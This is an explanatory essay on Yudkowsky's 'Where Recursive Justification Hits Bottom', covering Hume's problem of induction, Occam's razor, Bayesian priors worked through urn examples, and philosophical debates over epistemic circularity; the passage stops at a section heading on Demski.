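# Yudkowsky's "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" and the justification of one's own reasoning

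## The problem of justifying a way of reasoning

*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI safety. He published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 8 July 2008. It later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of that blog, and into the Sequences, the collected edition of his essays from those years. Yudkowsky asks how anyone can defend the most basic methods of thought, such as learning from experience and preferring simple theories, when every defence already uses them.

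The question is much older than the essay. It belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of belief, and it involves two classical problems. David Hume's problem of induction is how to justify drawing conclusions about what people have not observed from what they have. The regress of justification arises from the demand that every reason be supported by a further reason. Yudkowsky approached both as a Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed mathematical rule, and he conceded at the outset that the rule eliminates neither problem.

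### Hume's dilemma

Induction means expecting the unobserved, including the future, to resemble what people have already observed. Hume, a Scottish philosopher, asked in 1739 and again in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* of 1748 what reasoning supports it. His example was bread. Bread of a certain look has nourished people in the past, and they expect the next loaf of that look to nourish them too. These are two different propositions, and Hume wanted to know what carries the mind from one to the other. His argument runs roughly as follows, in the reconstruction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives:

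1. The inference from past loaves to the next loaf presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this the Uniformity Principle.
2. Any argument for the principle is either demonstrative, which means that it proceeds by pure thought, or probable, which means that it draws on experience.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. A change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, so no demonstrative argument yields the principle.
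4. A probable argument already presupposes the principle, because all reasoning from experience does. To use such an argument here is, in Hume's words, "evidently going in a circle".
5. So there is no argument for the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.

For the third step, Hume imagined a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every way except that it tastes of salt or feels like fire. Nobody expects to find such a thing, but anyone can conceive of it, and no proof from definitions can rule it out. The same is true of a morning when the sun does not rise.

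The fourth step rules out the most common answer, that induction has an excellent record. That record consists entirely of past cases, so using it to support induction tomorrow assumes that past success bears on tomorrow. Yudkowsky notes that someone who appeals to the laws of gravitation and nuclear physics instead of past sunrises still has to say why those laws will hold tomorrow. Hume had made much the same point about what he called the secret powers of bodies, arguing that the inner nature of bread could change while its colour and texture stayed the same.

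None of this led Hume to give up induction. He attributed it to custom, a habit that makes the mind expect heat when it sees flame, and he thought this habit served people better than slow and fallible reasoning would. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of induction. Interpreters still disagree about how much he meant to conclude. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that reasoning does not produce inductive beliefs. Most readers have added the premise that an inference with no chain of reasoning behind it is unjustified, and so have taken him for a sceptic about induction. The sceptical argument is the one that needs an answer, whether or not Hume made it.

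### Occam's razor

Some philosophers have tried to answer Hume by appealing to explanation. They argue that a long run of sunrises needs explaining, and that the best explanation is a law of nature, which will still hold tomorrow. But a law that holds only until this evening would fit every observation so far equally well. John Foster, who defended the approach, answered that a law restricted to one period is "inherently more puzzling" than one that holds at all times. Perhaps it is, but this is a preference for the simpler of two theories that fit the facts, so the defence of induction depends on Occam's razor, the principle that among such theories the simpler ones are more likely to be true.

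As practical advice the razor is fairly easy to defend, at least where "simple" means having few and concise principles, since such theories are easier to work with. It is harder to defend the claim that simplicity is evidence for truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* surveys the attempts. Early modern thinkers could appeal to a God who had made an orderly world, but few philosophers today are content with that. Richard Swinburne holds that the claim is an ultimate principle, known prior to experience, but this ends the inquiry without giving a doubter any new reason to accept it. Elliott Sober denies that the razor has any single justification. He thinks an appeal to simplicity is reasonable in a particular field when background facts about that field support it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes the same view of one common use of the razor, positing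 a single cause for two correlated events. Where this is plausible, its justification usually depends on empirical assumptions.

Sober's account fits scientific practice well, but it cannot justify induction, because people learn the background facts it relies on by induction. The more ordinary defence of simplicity, that simple theories have done well on past problems, fails to justify induction for the same reason. Yudkowsky asks why past success should mean that they will do well tomorrow. This defence uses induction to support simplicity, while Foster's argument uses simplicity to support induction, so relying on both is circular. Sober himself suggested that "why should simplicity count at all?" may, like "why be rational?", have no answer that avoids a circle.

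### The regress of justification

The difficulty is more general than these two principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives two examples. In the first, a man predicts that Fred will die soon because Fred has cancer, then admits that the cancer is only a hunch. His prediction is unjustified, because a belief he has no justification for cannot justify another. In the second, he bases the prediction on a short "lifeline" across Fred's palm. Anyone can see the line, but he has no reason to think that lines on a palm are related to length of life. So it seems that a believer needs justification both for the evidence and for the claim that the evidence makes the conclusion probable.

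Induction and Occam's razor are claims of that second sort, about what makes what probable, so doubts about them spread to nearly everything else a person believes. Some philosophers reject the demand to justify the link. They hold that it confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that the belief is justified, and that only someone who sets out to show this needs an argument for the link. Yudkowsky does not take this position. He wants to say that everything needs justification, including methods of reasoning.

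Anyone who accepts the demand can repeat it. Each reason needs a further reason, so the chain must stop somewhere, return to its start, or run on forever. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus used these three options to argue that people should suspend judgement about everything, and philosophers know them as Agrippa's trilemma. There are four standard responses:

- Foundationalism holds that the chain stops at basic beliefs, which have justification without drawing it from other beliefs. "I have a headache" is a typical candidate.
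- Coherentism denies that justification runs along a chain at all. A belief has it by fitting into a coherent web of beliefs, each of which helps to support the rest.
- Infinitism accepts that the chain never ends and sees no harm in this, provided that a person could always supply a further, different reason.
- Scepticism holds that none of these will do and that nobody has justification for believing anything. An awkward consequence is that nobody could have justification for believing scepticism.

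The sceptical answer still has defenders. Burns (2020), in *Agrippa's trilemma*, argues that the sceptic's standard is modest because it requires only some reason, however weak, that might convince a person who did not already hold the belief. Even this standard is hard to meet for induction, because a person who did not already expect the future to resemble the past would have no reason to be convinced by any evidence that it will.

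Stopping the chain creates its own problem, and this is the one that concerns Yudkowsky. Some people argue that science also depends on unjustified assumptions, so it is a faith, and scientists have no business criticising other people's faiths. Yudkowsky finds the psychology of this argument odd, because the people who make it usually think well of faith, yet they say "science is based on faith too" in triumph and never as a compliment. He does not claim that this observation answers the argument. If a chain of reasons may end in an unjustified assumption, why can't it end in any assumption one likes?

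Foundationalists can partly reply that their basic beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. A woman with a headache, for example, has excellent justification for believing that she has one because she is directly aware of it. This is convincing for headaches, but the claims that the future will resemble the past and that the world favours simple theories go far beyond anything a person could be directly aware of, and it is much less clear what could justify them in the same way.

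### Why Bayesian updating does not remove the problem

Hume's third step does leave an opening. Pure thought cannot prove that the next loaf will nourish, but it might prove that the next loaf will probably nourish, and for that one would look to the mathematics of probability. Thomas Bayes worked out the central method, possibly in direct response to Hume. A reasoner begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the various hypotheses before seeing the evidence. When evidence E comes in, the reasoner moves its probability for each hypothesis H to

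P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H) is the prior. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so nothing so far depends on an assumption about the future.

Yudkowsky uses an urn to show where the assumption enters. Someone draws nine balls, 3 red and 6 white, and wants to know the probability that the tenth is red.

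Suppose first that the reasoner believes that the maker of the urn picked a number θ at random between 0 and 1, with no value favoured, and that every ball then has probability θ of being red. This is a uniform prior. A given sequence of 3 reds and 6 whites has probability θ³(1−θ)⁶, so after the draws each value of θ has a weight proportional to that quantity. The probability of red on the next draw is the average of θ under those weights:

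∫ θ⁴(1−θ)⁶ dθ ÷ ∫ θ³(1−θ)⁶ dθ, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

A standard result gives ∫ θᵃ(1−θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b! / (a+b+1)!. The top integral is therefore 4! 6! / 11! and the bottom one is 3! 6! / 10!. Their ratio is 4/11, or about 36%. The same calculation for r reds in N draws gives (r+1)/(N+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

Now suppose the reasoner instead believes that the urn began with 10 red and 10 white balls, and that nobody puts a ball back after drawing it. The nine draws have removed 3 red balls and 6 white ones, which leaves 7 red balls among the remaining 11. The probability that the next ball is red is 7/11, or about 64%.

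Before the first draw, both reasoners put the chance of red at one half. They then saw the same nine balls and applied the same rule correctly, but one ended up with an estimate above one half and the other below it. The reasoner with the uniform prior treated white balls as evidence of more white to come, while the one who believed the urn started with ten red and ten white balls reasoned that each white ball drawn left one fewer in the urn. Bayes' rule can't determine which of them is right, because they disagree about what the urn was like before anyone drew from it.

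A reasoner may also start with a prior that prevents it from learning from experience. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, describes an urn that a monkey has filled with ten balls, each red with probability 1/4 independently of the others. After three reds in a row, the probability that the fourth is red is still 1/4, because the colour of one ball is no evidence about the colour of the next. Treating every possible sequence of observations as equally likely, the natural way to avoid taking sides, also prevents learning. With two colours, half of the sequences that begin with any given run continue with red, so the probability of red stays at 1/2 whatever has been drawn.

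Laplace hoped to fix the prior by reason alone, through the principle of indifference, which gives hypotheses equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. But there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. For two draws, equal probabilities for the four sequences (red-red, red-white, white-red, white-white) make the chance of two reds 1/4. Equal probabilities for the number of reds (none, one or two) make it 1/3, as does the uniform prior on θ. Both divisions treat the possibilities evenly, but only the second lets a reasoner learn from the first draw. Under the second division, drawing a red ball raises the chance of another red from 1/2 to 2/3, while under the first it stays at 1/2.

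According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a prior that reason alone dictates. Many now follow Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage in holding that the laws of probability are the only constraint on priors, and that no prior is unreasonable in advance of experience. This view permits priors that prevent a reasoner from ever learning. Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, accepts this, concluding that such priors "must be permitted, however little we like the consequences". Colin Howson drew the more positive conclusion that Bayesian reasoning works like logic, in that it takes a reasoner soundly from premises to conclusions but does not supply the premises.

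Yudkowsky disagrees with critics who sometimes treat the need for a prior as a defect of Bayesianism that classical statistics avoids, and the urn example supports him. A statistician who has no prior and projects the observed frequency of 3 reds in 9 draws will put the chance of red at one third. That estimate makes sense if the draws are independent and the chance of red stays fixed, but it is badly off if the urn began with ten of each colour. By choosing a model, the statistician has made an assumption about how future draws relate to past ones.

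People can usually find out how someone filled an urn, but nobody can look up how many sunrises the universe started with. Yudkowsky imagines a person who is certain, before any observation, that each day's sunrise depends on a slip of paper drawn from a barrel, that the barrel holds a limited number of slips marked "Yes", and that no slip goes back in. If the barrel began with 10,000 slips marked "Yes" and 10,000 marked "No", then after 5,000 sunrises in a row the chance of another is 5,000 in 15,000, or one third. The sunrises don't weaken this person's belief in the barrel, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability that starts at 1. Each sunrise uses up another "Yes", so the believer, updating correctly every time, grows more confident that the sun won't rise the next day.

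## Yudkowsky's case for using reason to examine itself

The believer in the barrel started with a bad prior, and the obvious advice is not to start with one. Yudkowsky gives this advice himself, half in jest, and doubts that it will satisfy philosophers. Nobody chooses their first prior, and anyone who later wants to check it must do so with a mind that already depends on it. His essay is about what to do in that position. In its strongest form the argument runs:

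1. Whatever examines a mind's methods is that mind, using the methods it has. A person who hands the question to a computer program has still decided, by their own lights, to trust the program.
2. Nobody can get around this by arguing from no starting point. An argument moves only a listener who already follows some rules of inference, and no argument persuades a rock.
3. Someone who wonders whether to trust induction or Occam's razor can therefore leave the principle unexamined, examine it with part of their ability, or examine it with all of it.
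4. To leave it unexamined is to allow an exception to the rule that everything needs justification, and then other people can claim exceptions for whatever they like.
5. To examine it with part of one's ability gains nothing. The same mind is still the judge, and it is now more likely to judge badly.
6. So one should examine the principle with one's full ability, which includes the principle itself, and change it if it does badly.

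The conclusion is a policy, not a proof that induction works. Someone could accept all six steps and still worry that the examination will give the wrong answer, so Yudkowsky also describes what he finds when he carries it out.

### Why there is no neutral starting point

The second step comes from *Created Already In Motion*, which Yudkowsky posted about a week before the essay. He takes it from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. The Tortoise offers Achilles two premises: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise then supposes that a reader accepts both premises but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still does not draw the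 conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then the conclusion must be true, and so on without end.

No further premise will help, because the Tortoise already has all the premises he needs. He lacks the habit of believing B once he believes both A and "if A then B", the rule that logicians call modus ponens. Yudkowsky calls such a habit a "dynamic", meaning something a mind does rather than a sentence it stores. A rock has no such dynamics, so it would never reach a conclusion, however many premises a person recited to it.

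This is a good answer to Burns's sceptic, who asks for a reason that might persuade someone who does not already hold the belief. No argument for logic meets that standard either, so the sceptic would have to give up modus ponens along with induction. But one reader of the post objected that having to start somewhere does not mean one has started in the right place, and the points about rocks and tortoises do not answer that objection.

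Yudkowsky replies by asking why Occam's razor works, rather than how to argue for it to someone who rejects it. He had separated these two questions in *A Priori*, an essay from October 2007. He thinks the problem of persuading such a person may have no solution, while why the razor works is a question about brains and the world they are in. He compares a brain to an engine, which can run well whether or not anyone has argued for it. Natural selection built brains out of matter that did not think, so building them required no persuasion.

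He therefore has little patience with philosophers who, like Swinburne, call Occam's razor a truth known prior to experience. He sees this as an agreement not to press each other for reasons, and it doesn't explain how the brain arrives at the belief. He asks why a thirsty hunter-gatherer can't find water without looking, if brains can form accurate beliefs without observing anything. Swinburne could fairly answer that he claims such knowledge only for a few basic principles, but he would still need to explain how brains came to have those principles right.

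### Jaynes's rule

The fifth step draws on a rule of E. T. Jaynes, a Bayesian probability theorist, who insisted that a calculation use all the information available. Jaynes had to clear up paradoxes that other people created by using different information at different points in the same calculation. The urn from which someone drew 3 red balls and 6 white ones shows why the rule matters. Someone might know that the urn began with ten balls of each colour, but ignore this to seem impartial and use a uniform prior instead. They would then put the chance that the next ball is red at 4/11 instead of 7/11. The new estimate is no more neutral than the old one, because it also rests on an assumption, and a worse one.

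Yudkowsky extends the rule from information to methods. People sometimes have good reason to set a source aside. For example, investigators who suspect a firm of fraud will not let it audit its own books, and they can call in another auditor instead. But a person who consults another mind must still use their own to judge whether to believe it.

The extension has a limit, because a doubter need not accept that past success is evidence about the future. In *My Kind of Reflection*, a follow-up published on 10 July 2008, two days after the essay, Yudkowsky says that if you think induction works, you should use it, even when thinking about induction. Because this rule is conditional, it gives people who already trust induction a reason to keep using it when they examine induction itself, but it gives doubters no reason to start.

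### An ordinary deep question

If this is right, "Should I trust Occam's razor?" can be treated like any other deep question. Yudkowsky would ask how well a particular version of the razor has worked in practice, whether and how far probability theory supports it, and whether the universe looks like one where it would work. He treats his own brain the same way. It does not always work, but in 2008 it was much more powerful than any program he could have trusted instead, so he asks which sorts of problems it handles well.

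The mathematical support for Occam's razor is real but limited. In the discussion under the essay, a commenter called Unknown argued that some form of the razor is a logical necessity. The argument starts with an infinite list of rival hypotheses, at most one of them true, with only finitely many at each level of complexity. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 100 can have a probability of 1% or more, at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, and so on. For any threshold above zero, every hypothesis past some level of complexity must therefore fall below it, so no prior can favour complexity forever.

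Peter Turney, an AI researcher, replied that this holds for any ordering of the hypotheses, so it cannot help anyone choose between two of them. He was right, because a reasoner could rank the millionth hypothesis above all the simpler ones and still satisfy the theorem. The useful version of the razor, which is to prefer the simpler of two competing theories, has to be justified by its past success and by how the universe appears, and therefore by induction.

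Yudkowsky knows this, but he denies that it ends the questioning. He contrasts two people who rely on the same assumption. One cannot justify it but accepts it anyway and declines to look further. The other keeps examining it with all their intelligence, even though that intelligence depends on the assumption. An outsider might not be able to tell the two apart now, but the second could discover that the assumption is wrong.

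Turney described a way to examine beliefs one at a time. A person holds most beliefs fixed as a background, tests a single belief against them, then moves it into the background and tests another. He admitted that a false belief in the background can lock in a false conclusion. This procedure is good enough for most beliefs and isn't obviously circular. Induction is harder to examine because every test uses it, so it stays in the background even while it is being tested.

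### The loop

Yudkowsky says that when someone keeps asking why he believes what he believes, he ends up going round in a loop. He expects the future to resemble the past at "the simplest and most stable level of organization" he can find, and he gives three reasons for this rule. It has usually produced good results. If the universe is simple, he can see why it would. And if his observations are correct, he can see how his brain might have evolved to observe the universe with some accuracy. The first reason relies on induction, the second on Occam's razor, and the third on biology, which people learned by using both.

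The level of organisation matters in Yudkowsky's rule, which tells a reasoner to project the deepest regularity it can find. For humans, that means something like the laws of physics. One reader gave the example of a turkey that is fed every day for more than a hundred days and is most confident of its next meal the day before it is killed for Thanksgiving. The daily meals were a surface pattern, which broke because of more stable facts about farmers and holidays. The rule would not have saved the turkey, because it had no way to learn about Thanksgiving.

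When Yudkowsky uses reason to examine the brain's origins in natural selection, he finds grounds both to doubt and to trust the brain. Natural selection shaped human brains for life on the ancestral savanna, not for mathematics, so there are specific reasons to expect mistakes. But it also explains how brains could work at all, because it would quickly have eliminated minds hopelessly unsuited to reasoning.

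Yudkowsky describes two kinds of hopeless mind. One has an anti-Occamian prior, which assigns lower probability to simpler theories. The other follows an anti-Laplacian rule, under which an outcome becomes less likely the more often it has occurred. Philosophers call this counter-induction. The discussion under the essay includes a formula for it. After N draws that produced r red balls and w white ones, the chance that the next ball is red is (r+1)/(N+2) under Laplace's rule and (w+1)/(N+2) under the anti-Laplacian rule. After 5,000 sunrises without a failure, the chance of another is 5,001/5,002 under Laplace's rule and 1/5,002 under the anti-Laplacian rule.

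A mind like this can also examine itself with its full ability. Suppose it has made 5,000 predictions and every one was wrong. It applies its rule to this record and concludes that its next prediction has a 5,001/5,002 chance of being right. Yudkowsky imagines such beings answering "Because it's never worked for us before!" when asked why they keep a prior that never works.

Full self-examination leads different minds to opposite conclusions, and Yudkowsky grants that most randomly generated minds would settle into a coherent but mistaken view of themselves. He answers that human minds were not generated at random, because natural selection shaped them. An animal that grew more confident of finding water at a dry hole each time it found none would have left few descendants.

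Kalle Mikkola, another commenter, pointed out that natural selection can favor only what has worked in the past. To conclude that the brains it produced will work tomorrow, one has to assume that tomorrow will be like the past. Yudkowsky would not deny this, since natural selection is itself one stage of the loop. But it explains how accurate brains could have come about, and the anti-Laplacian has no comparable explanation. By ordinary biology, a lineage of anti-Laplacian minds should have died out.

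### The sheet of paper and the Bible

If a loop is allowed here, it is natural to ask why loops are bad anywhere. Yudkowsky thinks that people reject most circular logic for the same reason that they reflect on their minds in the first place: they want a causal story that explains how a belief came to be accurate. He tests this on a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. The first declares that everything on the sheet is true, and the second gives the mass of a helium atom as 20 grams. (The real figure is less than 10⁻²³ grams.)

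The two sentences are consistent with each other, and anyone who believes the first must believe the second. But they would be just as consistent if the second gave the mass as 30 grams, because helium itself had no influence on what the writer put down. If the trick worked, Yudkowsky says, a person could draw a true map of the universe in a living room with the blinds closed. Even someone who began by believing the sheet could see no reason for its number to match the atom's actual mass, and would have to regard a match as a miraculous coincidence.

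He adds that such a trick would violate the second law of thermodynamics, as he argues in an earlier essay, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. A belief is a physical state of a brain, so an accurate belief is a correlation between two physical systems. Suppose a glass of water is in one of four equally likely states, and a brain is independently in one of four equally likely states, each representing a guess about the water. There are sixteen equally likely combinations, or 4 bits of uncertainty. If every guess were correct, only four combinations would remain, or 2 bits. But the laws of physics never reduce sixteen possible states of a closed system to four. A brain can come to match the water only by interacting with it, and the lost uncertainty must reappear somewhere else, usually as heat.

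This argument works best for things that could have been otherwise, such as the positions of molecules. The mass of a helium atom, by contrast, is the same everywhere, and a lucky guess about it breaks no physical law. The example depends only on the weaker claim that a method has no tendency to produce true beliefs if it has no contact with what the beliefs are about. Induction does have this contact, at least when judged by inductive reasoning, since brains developed in contact with the world and still receive evidence from it. Yudkowsky admits that he is using his current mind to judge which of the two stories is plausible.

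His second test is someone who believes that the Bible is the word of God "because the Bible says so". This believer could copy the evolutionary defence and say that God put faith in people, so faith is trustworthy. But people who lose their faith notice, while still religious, that prayers go unanswered, that a God who consoles them cannot tell them the hundredth digit of pi, or that the story of creation and damnation makes little sense even on its own terms. Yudkowsky therefore does not ask believers to empty their minds of religion first and then judge it from outside.

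Yudkowsky accepts that the Bible's testimony about itself could in principle count as evidence. If it had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had been right about everything else, people would have reason to take seriously its claim to come from God, though they would still have to consider other authors with advanced knowledge, such as aliens. But he points out that the actual text describes grasshoppers as having four legs. In Bayesian terms, a book's claim to be reliable is evidence only to the extent that reliable authors are more likely than unreliable ones to make it. Unreliable authors make it readily, so the claim adds very little to the evidence from the rest of the book, and any reason to doubt the book is also a reason to doubt the claim.

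Yudkowsky holds induction to the same standard. If the future stopped resembling the past even at the most stable level, he would probably be dead, because his brain depends on chemistry continuing to work. If he survived, he would have to start questioning induction. His test of induction therefore differs from the sheet of paper, whose verdict would stay the same whatever happened to helium. But the test still relies partly on induction. Losing confidence in induction because it has begun to fail means expecting more failures after the recent ones, which is an inductive inference, whereas the anti-Laplacian would gain confidence in induction from the same failures.

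### What "My Kind of Reflection" adds

*My Kind of Reflection* traces the view to Yudkowsky's attempt to work out how to build an AI that rewrites its own source code and applies its own principles of reasoning as it does so. When he writes of using induction to support induction, he is thinking of an inductive AI that is considering a change to the part of itself that performs induction. He insists that the question is nothing special because he wants the AI to treat the transistors inside it exactly as it would treat transistors anywhere else. It should not have to switch off its preference for simplicity while it inspects the code for that preference.

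He also argues that philosophers should not call induction unjustifiable if they would not want the AI to delete it. This does not quite follow. Hume was content to rely on induction while denying that any argument supports it, and an AI could keep its inductive code because it sees no better replacement. The example does make the question practical, because the AI must either keep the code or change it, and suspending judgement amounts to keeping it.

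In the follow-up, Yudkowsky separates "Does induction work?" from "Why does induction work?" An AI that assigns a probability to the next observation is in effect asking whether induction works, and Yudkowsky allows it to answer by induction. The second question is why the universe is regular, which he regards as an unsolved mystery. He says that answering it with "because induction works" would be circular, and that answering "because I believe induction works" would be magical thinking. Hume's question falls between the two, since he was asking what reason anyone has to expect the next loaf to be nourishing, not what makes bread nourishing. Yudkowsky treats this as part of asking whether induction works, and a sceptic will feel that he has answered an easier question.

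Yudkowsky also denies that a mind deserves trust just because it is reflectively consistent, meaning that it would not change its own methods after examining them. Five accurate maps of a city will match each other, but so will a map drawn from imagination and four copies of it. An AI that rewrites itself is trying to get good results, and consistency is a side effect.

In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky describes Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone, refusing a pill that would make him want to, because he foresees what he would do after taking it. A contented murderer could refuse the opposite pill on the same grounds. Both are consistent, but that does not show that either man's aims are right. The example is about values, but consistency also fails to show that the anti-Laplacian's methods are right.

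Yudkowsky also expects the examination to lead to real revisions. He has little respect for "dutiful doubts", which people entertain to look fair-minded before returning to what they already thought. His example of a real revision is the idea of simplicity itself. To people, an angry Thor sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, which few can master. But as people learned more about how the universe works, they concluded that the equations are simpler in the sense that matters, because they take less information to specify, and they have tried to restate Occam's razor in mathematical terms. They used a rough version of the razor to find a better one. This is the best evidence in either essay that using reason to examine itself does more than confirm what people already believe, although it changed the measure of simplicity and not the preference for it. Yudkowsky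 would be suspicious of a much larger change. He thinks that improved foundations should still give 2 + 2 = 4, and that someone who concludes that the universe is not regular is trying too hard to be interesting.

Yudkowsky holds that circular logic is a fault within the object level, among claims about the world such as the mass of helium, and that a loop through the meta-level, where a mind considers how it comes to make such claims, is different. But he writes that he has not "formalized the exact difference" and is still trying to work out his theory of reflection. In the essay he had trusted common sense to tell the two apart, while conceding that a person with nothing but a scrap of paper reading "Trust me" would insist that their reasoning was a reflective loop.

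## The objection that the argument is circular

Common sense can deal with the scrap of paper, but it helps less with the anti-Laplacian, which follows all of Yudkowsky's recommendations. It consults its record, applies its methods at full strength and exempts nothing from scrutiny. If it ends up approving of itself this way, critics can fairly ask how much an ordinary person's approval of induction should count when it is reached by the same policy.

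### Two rules that support themselves

The anti-Laplacian formula is Laplace's with the two colours swapped. For example, we can apply each rule to its own record, counting a correct prediction as a red ball and a mistaken one as a white ball. The table shows the chance, by each rule's own formula, that its next prediction is right.

| The rule's record | By Laplace's rule | By the anti-Laplacian rule |
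|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 0 wrong | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 0 right, 8 wrong | 1/10 | 9/10 |

Laplace's rule supports itself when it has worked, and the anti-Laplacian rule supports itself when it has failed. This difference favours Laplace's rule only if one assumes that a rule that has worked is more likely to work again, which is induction. Most people will feel that the difference settles the matter, but an anti-Laplacian looking at the same table would conclude that Laplace's rule supports itself exactly when it is likely to fail.

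We can see without induction that the anti-Laplacian rule, unlike the Laplacian one, can keep supporting itself only while it keeps failing. Suppose an anti-Laplacian gets its ninth prediction right after eight failures. Its confidence in its next prediction drops from 9/10 to 9/11, and every further success lowers it again. One reader of the essay imagined such a reasoner at a rigged roulette wheel that pays out on whatever number he picks, so the longer he wins, the less he trusts his method. This is strange, but it won't trouble an anti-Laplacian that has always lost, because it expects to win the next bet.

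Philosophers debated this objection in the 1950s, when Max Black defended inductive rules with what he called self-supporting arguments. Larry Sanger's *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?* (2000) examines one of them in detail. The argument's rule allows a reasoner to infer "all As are B" from "all examined As have been B". Here the As are uses of the rule in arguments with true premises, and B means "successful". If every examined use has succeeded, the rule yields the conclusion that every use succeeds. Black denied that this was circular, on the grounds that the conclusion is not among the premises and a person can find out that past uses succeeded without first finding out that all uses do.

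Wesley Salmon replied in 1957 that a counter-inductive rule can support itself in the same way, because most of its past uses have failed and so, by the rule, the next one will probably succeed. The form of Black's argument doesn't exclude this one. Black also held that new evidence could make a self-supporting argument more than a repetition of what the reasoner already knew. Sanger allows that this might strengthen a rule people already have grounds to trust, but it doesn't explain how they got those grounds.

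William Alston and James Van Cleve instead held that two arguments of the same form can differ in what they justify. Alston's main case was perception, and Lynch and Silva set out his reasoning in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016). Someone recalls many beliefs they formed by sight, notes that those beliefs were true, and infers that their eyesight is reliable. But they know the beliefs were true only because they looked. Alston called this epistemic circularity, and argued that the conclusion can still be justified. On his view, a person who sees a cup has an adequate ground for believing it is there as long as their eyesight is reliable, even if they haven't first established that it is. Van Cleve defended induction in much the same way. On their view, Laplace's rule can justify belief in itself if induction works, and the anti-Laplacian rule can't if that rule doesn't work,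 however similar the two arguments look to the people making them.

Alston recognised that a crystal-ball gazer can offer the same defence. He later answered that people have learned, by using their senses, how the senses work and when to distrust them, and that a crystal ball may not give its users anything similar. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, argues that there is a more basic problem. If the premises can be justified without evidence that the source is reliable, almost any source can be used to support its own reliability, but if that evidence is required, the argument assumes its own conclusion.

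Lynch and Silva illustrate the problem with a disagreement. Susan sees a lake and believes there is a lake. Sally sees the same thing but believes that there is no lake and that she is inside a simulation. She always acts as if the lake were real, so she gets by perfectly well. Each can produce a flawless record for her own method. Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame Susan for losing some confidence at this point, and that she can offer no reason that Sally would recognise as one.

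Yudkowsky can accept most of this. He never expected to persuade the anti-Laplacian, and his comparison of the brain to an engine is close to Alston's view that a method needs only to be reliable. But he also asks what the alternative to induction is supposed to be, and whether anyone would rather trust a method because it has always failed. That last question is persuasive only to people who already reason inductively.

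### Rules and premises

A reader called Lake, commenting on Yudkowsky's follow-up, proposed a tidier way to separate good circular arguments from bad ones. A premise-circular argument lists its conclusion among its premises, while a rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to support the claim that this rule is reliable. The sheet of paper about helium seems to be premise-circular and the defence of induction rule-circular, so perhaps only premise-circularity is a fault.

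The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite relied on this distinction in lectures in 1946. He said that when someone argues inductively for induction, the reliability of induction is not an extra premise. Anyone who adds it as a premise will need another premise to connect it to the conclusion, and so on, as in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. Braithwaite was right about this, but as Sanger objects, the argument could still have other faults.

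Yudkowsky replied to Lake that Occam's razor could equally well be a premise, because it and many kinds of induction can be expressed as Bayesian priors. The urn example supports this, since the uniform prior and Laplace's rule are two descriptions of the same commitment. Whether a reasoner passed Lake's test would then depend on which description we used.

However, writing rules as priors lets a reasoner test them against each other. Suppose someone gives even odds to the hypotheses that draws from an urn follow Laplace's rule and that they follow the anti-Laplacian rule. She then draws eight reds in a row. The probability of this run is 1/9 under Laplace's rule and 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/9, or 1 in 362,880, under the anti-Laplacian rule. By Bayes' rule, her odds are now 40,320 to 1 in favour of Laplace's rule. If the colours had strictly alternated instead, the probabilities would have been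 1/630 under Laplace's rule and 1/126 under the anti-Laplacian rule, and she would now favour the anti-Laplacian rule by 5 to 1, so either rule could have lost the test.

It also casts doubt on how stable the anti-Laplacian is. In a LessWrong discussion, *What is an anti-Occamian prior?* (2023), John Wentworth described a world in which each observation is the opposite of what an ideal simplicity-preferring predictor expects. An agent that believed it lived there would usually be wrong in a world like ours, and Wentworth said that its failures would only make it more confident. In response to a joke along the same lines, another participant objected that this implies non-Bayesian reasoning.

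The numbers support the objection, at least for an agent that is not already certain of its rule. Under the anti-Laplacian rule the probability of n reds in a row is 1/(n+1)!, while under Laplace's rule it is 1/(n+1). A Bayesian who initially favoured the anti-Laplacian rule would therefore abandon it after a modest run of sunrises, unless it had started with a probability at or near zero for Laplace's rule. An agent can easily justify a rule by that same rule if it is certain of the rule or raises its confidence in hypotheses when they fail, but this is much harder if it updates by Bayes' rule and keeps some doubt.

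This is the best answer to Salmon's reply, but it is incomplete. A third hypothesis, that the draws follow Laplace's rule up to today and the anti-Laplacian rule from tomorrow, fits the eight reds exactly as well as Laplace's rule does. Only Occam's razor counts against this hypothesis, as with Foster's law restricted to one period.

### Demski's defence of circles

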